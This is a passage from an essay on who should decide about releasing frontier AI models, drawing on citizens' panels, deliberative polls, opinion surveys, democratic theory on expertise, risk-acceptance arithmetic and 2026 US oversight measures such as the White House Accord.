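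The arrangement lasted. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council had recalled the board to study commercial manufacturing, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) still required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines. But Harvard and MIT could accept the board's conclusion, and nobody knows whether its advice would have lasted if it had recommended a ban.

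### Sixty Belgians

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024), in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU*, describes a citizens' panel on AI that Belgium's foreign ministry organised during the country's presidency that year. The organisers sent letters to 16,200 randomly selected addresses, and 1,170 people volunteered. They drew 60 members from the volunteers, balancing the group by age, sex, region and social background but deliberately including extra young people. The panel met over three weekends between February and April, and each member received €320.

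Members were unusually direct in saying that experts should only advise, and that elected officials should make the final decisions and explain how they had used the advice. They wanted governments to have neutral, independent and public experts who knew as much as the industry's own. One suggestion was to pair politicians with experts, as some companies pair a general manager with a technical one. Europeans chose a similar arrangement in experiments that involved no study, so learning about AI does not seem to have made the Belgians want experts to rule or to be left out.

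The organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. These are average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
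| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Members' trust in AI rose by 1.2 points, while their trust in the governments that regulate it changed by only 0.1 points. Three members dropped out, leaving 57. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the average change would have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{57}$, or about 0.13 points. The rise in trust in AI would then be far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the changes in trust in government.

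The cause of the rise is less clear, because the panel had no comparison group and its speakers may have steered it. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) watched the sessions and counted more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but saw no trade unions or digital rights campaigners. The organisers thought members were too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the speakers for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. The consultancy Missions Publiques lists coordinating and briefing the experts among its tasks in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", meaning that it made existing policy look as if it came from the public.

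The charge is convincing about the choice of speakers but less so about the members' conclusions. The panel wanted the law to treat AI-generated deepfakes as high-risk, although the EU had just agreed an AI Act that did not. It also warned that a few companies had too much power and suggested a universal basic income as an option. Members evidently felt free to depart from official policy. Their greater trust in AI is more suspect, because favourable speakers could easily have produced it. Their views on expertise are harder to explain this way, since few experts would gain from a rule that limited them to giving advice.

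### Panels in Switzerland and Ireland

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers invited people at 7,000 random addresses to complete a survey. Of the 734 who replied, 177 were willing to attend. The organisers then selected 40 by a draw weighted to correct for volunteers being more educated than the other respondents.

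The survey suggests that, beforehand, people could trust researchers more than officials and still want officials in charge. Universities and research institutes were the most trusted to develop and use AI responsibly, with 57% of respondents giving them a high rating, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. But when asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, and 6% chose technology companies, while 27% did not know.

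The assembly proposed a similar division of work. Members wanted a new federal office to set and carry out AI policy, and an independent body to audit whether companies and other users followed good practice. They also wanted politicians, experts and citizens to assess the results together, for instance through further citizens' assemblies. Members approved the final text as a group, so it does not show how many of them had changed their minds about who should govern AI.

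The Swiss assembly also depended heavily on its organiser for information. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the main introduction to AI and spoke again on the second day. The assembly also heard from two members of parliament and a speaker from CH++, a Swiss technology policy organisation. Its members left with a more favourable view of AI. Among other things, they proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient.

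This does not mean that Salathé was biased. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and an impartial teacher could have had the same effect. But members can judge only what they hear, and they may not notice that an argument is missing. A better safeguard would be to let critics of AI choose some of the speakers, or let members call their own witnesses.

An Irish panel on AI in health care also recommended a regulator, with powers set by law, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Its 24 members met from September to December 2024. The organiser, IPPOSI, brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry, so it was not an obvious opponent of AI companies.

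None of these panels had to decide whether a company could release a particular frontier model. The Belgian organisers left out technical explanations because they thought members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". The Cambridge board is therefore a closer precedent for such a decision, although it dealt with a different technology half a century ago.

### Forums that leave companies in charge

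Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a larger format called a deliberative poll. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer again. A control group that doesn't take part in the discussions can help separate their effect from other influences. If $P$ is support for a proposal among participants and $C$ is support in the control group, then

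$$\text{effect}=(P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

If support rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, the discussions would account for 8 points of the participants' 12-point rise. The Belgian figures cover only the change among participants, so by that measure all 12 points would have seemed to come from the panel.

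Control groups also need to be large enough. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers a forum with Meta on AI chatbots that had 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers a later forum with nearly 900 participants in five countries and a control group of 1,033. On Colorado's AI law, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared only 52 participants from Colorado with 67 other residents. With groups that small, a gap of up to about 18 points between their final answers could be due to chance.

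The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's forum in November 2025 involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. This was a stronger safeguard against one-sided information than the Belgian panel had.

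Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these with safeguards, such as users having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They wanted the final say over their own agents, but this doesn't show whether they wanted companies, experts or governments to decide which agents should exist. The forum's guiding questions were about how people should use agents and where they saw the most value in them.

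Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) accurately calls the exercise "public consultation". It doesn't commit the companies to following the results, so they kept all their power to decide. They would have shared some of that power if they had named a specific decision beforehand and agreed to follow the participants' choice.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs a much broader exercise called Global Dialogues. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds of online questions. The project's reports are closer to a detailed poll than to deliberation, the project's own term, because they describe what people think and why, not how discussion changed their views. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, also from the project, found that people trusted only public research institutions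 and family doctors more than their AI chatbots.

Governments can ignore the public just as companies can. The Belgian members asked for their work to be followed up, but their broad "vision" gave ministers few specific proposals to accept or reject. In California, the state government invited every resident to give views on AI through an online programme. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the results will "help guide" policy, which commits the governor to very little. Because anyone could join, the results may mostly reflect the views of people who already cared about AI.

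In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would make it harder for a sponsor to choose speakers who suit it. But governments might not feel obliged to carry out the decisions of an assembly that none of them had set up.

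### Whether other people accept the advice

People outside a panel have not heard the evidence, so they have to decide whether to trust its members, much as they do with experts. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, argues that giving a panel power requires everyone else to defer to it blindly. Supporters of such panels might reply that outsiders have a reason to trust members who are ordinary citizens with nothing to gain.

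Referendums offer a rough test, because a few governments have held them after a citizens' panel considered the issue. None of these referendums was about AI.

| Proposal | Year of vote | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| New voting system for British Columbia | 2005 | 58% |
| The same voting system, second attempt | 2009 | 39% |
| New voting system for Ontario | 2007 | 37% |
| Allowing the Irish parliament to legalise abortion | 2018 | 66% |
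| Replacing the Irish constitution's words on women's duties in the home | 2024 | 26% |

These results suggest that voters do not simply defer to panels. In British Columbia, support for the same assembly's proposal fell from 58% to 39% in four years, and the government had set a threshold of 60%. The Irish vote on abortion matched the panel's recommendation, but opinion had been moving in that direction for years, and many people would have voted yes without the panel. The government had changed the assembly's wording before the 2024 defeat, so that result is not clearly a rejection of the assembly.

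Experimental evidence is also discouraging. In Vittori and colleagues' study of Italians, consulting citizens before parliament decided did not clearly change how acceptable people found the decision. But the experiment did not describe a panel that had studied the evidence, and such a panel might affect acceptance more.

Members of the Belgian panel gained confidence in what citizens drawn by lot could achieve, but a panel can influence outsiders only if they know about it. Although the organisers invited the press every weekend, very few journalists came.

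The Cambridge board worked in the middle of a public controversy, so it did not have this problem. There seem to be no polls of what other residents thought of its advice. But The Harvard Crimson reported that two biologists who had followed the dispute closely, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, both praised the board's work, even though they disagreed about whether the research should go ahead.

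## Whether public deference makes expert power legitimate

In the polls that offer them as an answer, independent experts beat both governments and AI companies as the people Americans trust to make decisions about AI. Someone who wanted to give such experts power over frontier models could build a simple argument on this result:

1. People want independent experts to decide about frontier AI.
2. People who want someone to decide have consented to that person's decisions.
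3. Anyone who has people's consent has the right to decide for them.

All three premises have problems. If they were all true, independent experts would have the right to decide about frontier AI, and a good poll would be enough to prove it.

### What a poll answer can authorise

The first premise is overstated, since fewer than half of the respondents in the Anthropic and Navigator polls named experts. People who defer to experts are free to give up their own say, but they can't consent for those who named somebody else and would still have to live with the experts' decisions. Yet in Howell's research on gene editing, the people who deferred most to scientists were also less keen on consulting the public.

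The second premise equates an opinion with permission. A patient who tells a pollster that she trusts surgeons has not agreed to an operation. To consent, she has to know who will operate, what the operation is and what might go wrong, and she can still change her mind on the day. A poll respondent doesn't know who would sit on a panel of AI experts, what they would decide on or what might go wrong, and has no reason to think that the answer commits anyone to anything.

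Even a fairly specific survey answer can cover very different bodies, and someone who wants one might strongly oppose another. In RAND's survey, people could choose "a multinational partnership", which would fit two proposals that Sargent and colleagues discuss. One is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would register approved operators and inspect the sites where they train models. The other is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which member states would fund jointly and which could run frontier systems itself.

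Cristina Lafont rejects the third premise, even for people who consent freely and can withdraw their consent. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens who authorised a dictator to make every political decision would not be living in a democracy just because they could dismiss him later. The comparison is extreme, since an AI regulator would have one narrow job, and courts and politicians could restrain it while it held power. But defending the regulator on those grounds concedes Lafont's point, because the defence relies on continuing control rather than on the original consent.

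A legislature can supply most of what a poll lacks. A law that creates an AI regulator names the body, limits its powers and applies to people who opposed it, and a later legislature can repeal it. Favourable polls might help explain why politicians passed the law, but the regulator's authority comes from the law and would be the same if its ratings were very low.

### Knowing better and being in charge

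The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the reasoning that experts don't need anyone's consent because they know best. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If knowing best gave people the right to rule, whether Catholics should govern everyone else would depend only on whether they were correct. Estlund thinks the argument is no better when made for economists, and the same is true for AI researchers.

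He does allow that expertise can justify authority if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Reasonable people, in this sense, may be mistaken but are not crazy or vicious. He doubts that any ranking of citizens by political wisdom would pass this test. Educated people, for example, differ from others in class and race, and even after researchers adjust for those differences, people could reasonably suspect that some unidentified trait skews educated people's judgement.

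AI experts invite a similar suspicion. People who devote their careers to AI probably liked the technology to begin with, and in Pew's survey they were far more optimistic about it than the public. A citizen can accept that experts read test results better than she does and still doubt that they are the right people to decide how much danger is worth accepting.

The political philosopher Jason Brennan favours epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more. In his reply to Estlund, *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that superior knowledge does not entitle anyone to power, but argues that ignorance and irrationality can disqualify people from it. In his view, citizens shouldn't have to live under laws chosen by voters who ignored the evidence, just as a defendant shouldn't go to prison because of a jury that ignored it. He concludes that rule by the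 well-informed would at least be less unjust than letting everybody vote.

Brennan's principle is a good reason to keep incompetent people away from decisions about dangerous models, but it does not show who should make those decisions. Even if voters are unfit, someone still has to explain why a particular panel should take over, which is Estlund's question again. The principle also disqualifies a company that releases a model without knowing how dangerous it is, because the company is making an incompetent decision on behalf of everyone the model could harm.

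Estlund himself has since set out what may be the epistocrats' best argument. Under democracy, people have the same legal power over one another. Estlund's *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) compares the right to this equality with an adult's right to make her own mistakes. Other people may not normally overrule her merely because they would choose better, but they may overrule a small child, whose judgement is poor, to prevent serious harm. If a large enough gap in competence can justify overruling one person, perhaps it can justify overruling an electorate, especially as voters' mistakes also hurt other people. Estlund insists that democrats need an answer to this argument, and thinks they may well have one.

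The argument has some force for frontier AI. If voters were about to allow a model that would probably kill millions of people, it would be hard to insist that their equal say mattered more than preventing those deaths. But an epistocrat has to show both that the public's judgement is very poor and that a particular group would do much better, and AI experts can't yet show the second because they disagree so widely about catastrophic risk. The gap in competence also depends on the question. Experts are far better than the public at interpreting a safety test, but nobody has shown that they are better at deciding how much danger to accept in return for better medicine.

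*Estlund on Epistocracy* gives a further reason not to hand a decision to whoever would choose most skilfully. Different decision-makers may have different options. Suppose an expert panel can only approve a model or block it, while a legislature can also pay hospitals to improve their computer security before the release. The legislature might get a better result even if it chooses less skilfully.

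### Citizens set the aims and experts find the means

If the public's competence varies with the question, it makes sense to divide the work. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in his chapter of Mansbridge and colleagues' *Deliberative Systems* (2016), proposes a division that he says keeps citizens "in the driver's seat". Citizens choose society's basic aims, meaning the things they value for their own sake and the trade-offs between them. They choose by voting for parties that offer different packages of aims. Politicians, officials and experts then work out how to achieve the aims that win.

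*Values only voting* (2017) uses trade policy to explain why Christiano limits citizens' task in this way. To choose sensibly between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one, voters would need to know a lot of economics, and they have jobs and families. But they learn what they care about from everyday life. Christiano adds that people have a greater stake in an equal say over aims than over scientific theories, because choices of aims reflect the chooser's background and interests much more.

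The division works only if experts faithfully pursue the aims that citizens chose, and citizens can hardly check this themselves. Christiano suggests that parties and interest groups can do much of the checking. Their members share aims, so they have some reason to trust the experts among them. Knowledge also passes along a chain of people who each understand part of what the previous person knows. An AI researcher could explain a safety test to a policy analyst, who explains it to a legislator or a journalist, who explains it to voters. Rival parties have their own experts, who are eager to point out mistakes, and an expert who makes serious mistakes can lose reputation and influence.

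Christiano claims only that a democracy *can* work like this, and admits the evidence is incomplete. AI is a hard case for his view, because a party that wants its own experts to check a company's claims may struggle to find any who know the company's unreleased models.

Lafont's account of "blind deference" explains what goes wrong when nobody has set the aims. She distinguishes three kinds. Deference is informationally blind if I know nothing about the issue, and reflectively blind if I have no reason for choosing the person I defer to. It is politically blind if I have no reason to expect that person to decide as I would if I had the relevant information and time to think, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Lafont objects only to politically blind deference.

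*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* objects that deferring to technical experts isn't blind, because the experts' greater knowledge gives citizens a good reason to defer. Lafont can accept that this deference is not reflectively blind and still object that this knowledge gives citizens no reason to think the experts share their priorities. Many people who tell pollsters that independent experts should decide about AI may have a reason to trust the experts' knowledge but not their priorities.

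Lafont is not much concerned that citizens lack technical knowledge. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she writes that experts may even make important decisions, such as setting interest rates, provided that the public has first settled the goals and priorities behind them through an inclusive political process. By this standard, citizens could defer to a panel that enforced a publicly agreed limit on risk, but they would be deferring blindly if the panel could use any limit it liked.

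### The case against democratising AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation, and that much of it would duplicate existing institutions. He also argues that participation takes resources, which leads to new injustices. For example, people with more free time would presumably have more influence. He thinks participation would also create new moral blind spots, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters want to correct.

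Himmelreich is persuasive about most AI, since hardly anyone thinks the public should vote on the design of a spam filter. His case is weaker for a model that could endanger people who have never used it, because they can't protect themselves by choosing another product. They can reasonably ask who accepted the danger on their behalf. The worry about duplication also applies only if some public institution already makes these decisions, and AI companies still make most release decisions themselves.

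Himmelreich does not recommend rule by experts either. He wants to make AI more democratic through better administrative and executive bodies, which is quite close to what Christiano and Lafont want. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They regard eight arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising it may have drawbacks. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means, so some of the dispute may be about words.

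In an essay for Publix, Annette Zimmermann criticises a common defence of leaving frontier AI decisions to the companies, which is that only they have the knowledge, resources and speed to beat undemocratic rivals. This defence commits the expert/boss fallacy of inferring authority from expertise, and adds an appeal to competition. Competition might be a good reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't give the companies the authority to decide.

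### How a layperson can judge an expert

Even if citizens set the aims, they still have to rely on experts for the facts. That reliance is reasonable only if they can tell good experts from bad ones, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed in *Experts* (2001). According to Moore's *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* (2020), Goldman thinks lay people can use outside evidence such as credentials, conflicts of interest and a record of predictions. For example, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens when predicted.

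Forecasts of AI catastrophe are much harder to check. Suppose one expert thinks each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Fifty models then come out without a catastrophe. The probability of this is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, if the first expert is right, and $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%, if the second is. The clean record therefore favours the second expert by only about 1.6 to 1. AI experts could build a more useful record by making smaller predictions, such as how long a model's safeguards will hold up against outsiders trying to get round them.

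The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that relying on experts is compatible with democracy as long as citizens can judge whom to trust. Her *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) offers tests of expertise, honesty, responsiveness to evidence, and consensus that anyone with a high-school education and web access could use. She applied them to climate change. A petition against the theory of global warming reportedly had 31,072 signers, but according to Wikipedia's article on it, only 3,697 of them claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed relevant doctorates, it found one active researcher.

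If an AI company announced that its new model gives cyberattackers no significant help, the company's safety team would do well on expertise, since nobody knows the model better. Anderson's detailed ranking is less useful here than for climate science, because it relies on doctorates, peer-reviewed articles and citations. Someone can be very good at finding dangerous abilities in AI models without any of these.

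On honesty, the company has a conflict of interest because it earns money if people believe the claim. Anderson treats this as a reason for doubt, not proof of dishonesty. A citizen can also look for misleading statements. If the company tested the model on ten kinds of attack but its announcement mentions only the seven with reassuring results, it is cherry-picking. Outsiders can discover this only if they know that it tested ten.

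Responsiveness to evidence may be the most useful of the tests, because a lay person can often apply it without understanding the technical details. If an outside evaluator reports that a company's model wrote a working attack, the company could explain why the result is misleading, rerun the evaluation or change the model. If it only repeats that the model is safe, it fails the test. Anderson also counts it against people if they refuse to share data "for no good reason". An AI company may have a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack from the public, but that would not excuse it from sharing them with a trusted evaluator.

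The company's claim will fail the test of consensus on the day of release, when perhaps three or four groups have examined the model. Anderson advises suspending judgement until trustworthy experts agree. A citizen can do that, but a government has to either allow the release or stop it. If the government allows the release while everyone suspends judgement, the company gets the same outcome as if everyone had believed its claim.

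People who can apply these tests may still not do so. Anderson cites Kahan's finding that people more readily accept someone as an expert when his views suit their values. She also blames partisan media and political segregation, and thinks a more democratic culture of debate could help.

### What chance of catastrophe is acceptable?

Anderson's tests help people decide whom to believe, but a decision to release a model also requires a judgement about how much danger to accept. A government that wants to block excessively risky models needs an estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe and a limit on the chance it will allow. The estimate is largely factual, but the limit is a value judgement about risks that some people impose on others.

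Suppose experts agree that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. They also agree that its medical uses will save 300 lives. The expected number of deaths from an attack is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 1{,}000{,}000=100$$

A man who cares only about the expected number of lives will want the company to release the model, since the 300 lives it is expected to save outnumber the 100 expected deaths from an attack. His sister thinks exposing people to a deadly risk is much worse than failing to save them, so she gives the deaths from an attack four times as much weight. She therefore counts them as 400 against the 300 lives saved, and wants the government to block the model. They accept the same facts, and expertise in machine learning would not help either of them persuade the other.

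They might also disagree about who bears the risk. The company's shareholders and customers gain from the model's release, but people who have never used the model share the risk, including people abroad who can't vote in the country that approves the release.

The limit also depends on how often companies release models. If they release 20 a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is

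$$1-0.9999^{200}\approx 2\%$$

A public that would accept 1 in 10,000 for a single model might not accept 1 in 50 for a decade of them.

This seems to suit Christiano's division of labour, in which experts estimate the chance and politicians who answer to voters set the limit. Lafont makes the same distinction when discussing the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists and economists could tell people what choices they faced, but she thinks it was up to citizens to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

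### When values get into the estimate

The distinction is harder to maintain once experts start working on the estimate. Moore points to what philosophers of science call inductive risk. Anyone who accepts a claim might be wrong, so deciding how much evidence is enough requires judging whether it would be worse to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

Suppose 200 testers try to plan an attack with a model's help and four succeed. The best estimate of the success rate is 2%, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, the top of the 95% confidence interval. With a legal limit of 3%, the model passes if experts use the 2% figure and fails if they use the 5% figure. Using the lower figure makes them more likely to approve a dangerous model but less likely to block a safe one, and the data don't determine which mistake is worse.

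Experts make more choices when they turn a success rate into a chance of catastrophe. They have to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe and how many years ahead to look, and guess how many people will attempt an attack. If one expert assumes ten attempts a year and another assumes a hundred, their estimates of successful attacks per year will differ by a factor of ten, even if they agree on the success rate.

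Experts can also miss facts that other people know. Moore recalls that when experts from Britain's agriculture ministry assessed how Chernobyl fallout had affected Cumbrian farmers' sheep, they failed to recognise what the farmers knew. Similarly, the people who run a hospital's computers may know better than any AI researcher how long it would take to fix a security flaw there.

Christiano accepts that experts disagree, and treats the expert community as a filter that removes theories with no serious support. Politicians are then free to act on any theory that remains, even if they can't explain why it is better than the others. This is reasonable when the remaining theories lead to similar policies. But AI experts disagree so much about catastrophic risk that the filter would probably leave estimates above and below any limit a government is likely to set. Whoever chose the experts could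 then largely determine whether the risk was judged acceptable.

Even so, the distinction between facts and values remains useful. Experts who want a model blocked can report 5% instead of 2%, but they can't honestly report forty successes if there were four. They can also report both figures and show how the estimate changes with the number of attempted attacks. Politicians can say in advance which mistake worries them more, for instance by requiring that even the higher figure stay below 3%.

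Anne Jeffrey makes a similar suggestion in her defence of "limited epistocracy", meaning rule by specialised institutions in areas where their expertise becomes politically relevant. She argues that such institutions can be compatible with political inclusion if their directives leave citizens several workable options. An AI panel that offered politicians a choice of limits would meet this condition. But it would still have some power nobody meant to give it, because politicians can settle only the choices they know the experts are making.

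## Which forms of AI oversight fit the evidence

Americans disagree about who should decide on frontier AI, but large majorities support specific rules for the companies that build it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults surveyed in mid-June supported requiring companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported requiring an independent review before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards.

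People also seem to want different bodies to write the rules and test the models. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In it, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. For writing the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, while only 16% thought each company should write its own. (People could evidently choose more than one answer.)

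Most Americans thought the government was doing too little even before it began to intervene in releases. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens held this view in February and March 2026, as did 53% of Republicans.

### What the polls leave out

Verasight's 89% probably includes many people without a settled opinion. Supporters and opponents add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no option to say they were unsure. When other questions in the survey offered that option, between a third and just over half of respondents chose it. The share who *strongly* supported each rule may be a better guide. It was 55% for publishing test results, 53% for independent review and 45% for the power to block.

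The question about blocking also leaves out the hardest part of the decision. It describes a system already "found to pose a risk", so respondents did not have to consider who made that finding or, since every powerful model poses some risk, how large the risk was.

None of Verasight's three questions mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac did mention one, asking about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 80% in the Gallup survey wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. But many people do not regard slower development as a drawback. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These people may see slower development as a reason to support safety standards.

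A harder survey question would make respondents choose between safety rules and something else they want. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must have wanted both that lead and safety rules that slow development, but Gallup did not report which they would give up.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how good the review is. Let $q$ be the chance that a model would cause a disaster, $L$ the number of people it would then kill, and $c$ the chance that reviewers find the danger in time. If the model would otherwise save $b$ lives a day and the review takes $D$ days, the review saves more lives than it costs when

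$$q\,c\,L>b\,D$$

Suppose one model in a thousand would kill 100,000 people, and reviewers would catch three-quarters of such models. A review then saves 75 lives on average, so a 30-day delay is worthwhile if the model would have saved fewer than 2.5 lives a day. If reviewers caught only 30%, the threshold would fall to one life a day. Someone could reasonably support the first review and oppose the second, but their answer to a question about "independent review" would not show which one they had in mind.

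### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

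The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies then agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

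Poll support for independent review is not evidence of support for this arrangement. Verasight asked about requiring a review before deployment, but the accord creates no legal requirement, and auditors cannot stop a release even if they find the controls inadequate. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies also play a large part in setting the standard. They agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, an approach that 53% favoured in the Gallup survey. But the January deadline is for each company's internal standards, which is closer to the option that only 16% chose. In June, Verasight found that 43% of Americans thought the industry's proposals for regulating itself were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

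Government advice may arrive too late to influence the first standards. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. It commissioned a report from the president's scientific advisers on cybersecurity, biological threats and the control of AI models. The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies are due to have their standards in place.

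Financial auditing shows what can happen when a company hires its own auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The AI accord has a layer for checking the company's controls, but nobody outside the company is responsible for checking the auditor.

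The independent board committee could be a stronger safeguard, because directors can dismiss executives. But directors who use this power may soon lose it. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within a week, after staff and investors protested, he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

Still, the accord may produce some useful audits long before Congress passes a law. Some states are also starting to replace promises with legal requirements. ML Strategies, a consultancy, describes a bill passed in Illinois as the first state requirement for annual, independent audits of frontier models. An annual audit could reveal whether a company follows its own procedures, but the company might release several models between audits.

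### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

The American government has also begun to review models itself. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to certain models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order provided for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic intelligence. The order also expressly ruled out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

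Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, issuing an export-control directive that required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Presumably it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. The government then relaxed the controls, and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

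The withdrawal probably changed how other companies understood "voluntary". On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Altman publicly called this "bad news". The government cleared the model for wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

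The legal basis for such a system is uncertain. Lawyers writing for Just Security argue that the president could not have imposed compulsory licensing through the June order, because the order cites no law that authorises it. Export controls have a legal basis, but Congress did not design them for approving AI models.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and suggests that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, with which it had been fighting over the military use of Claude. This is a guess, but the public could not rule it out because the government did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether the models were dangerous.

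The government finished its voluntary framework around the start of August and discussed it with leading companies at the White House, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports. It did not publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A small company could therefore spend months building a model without knowing what standard it will have to meet. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists which models the framework covers among the things that remain unclear. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

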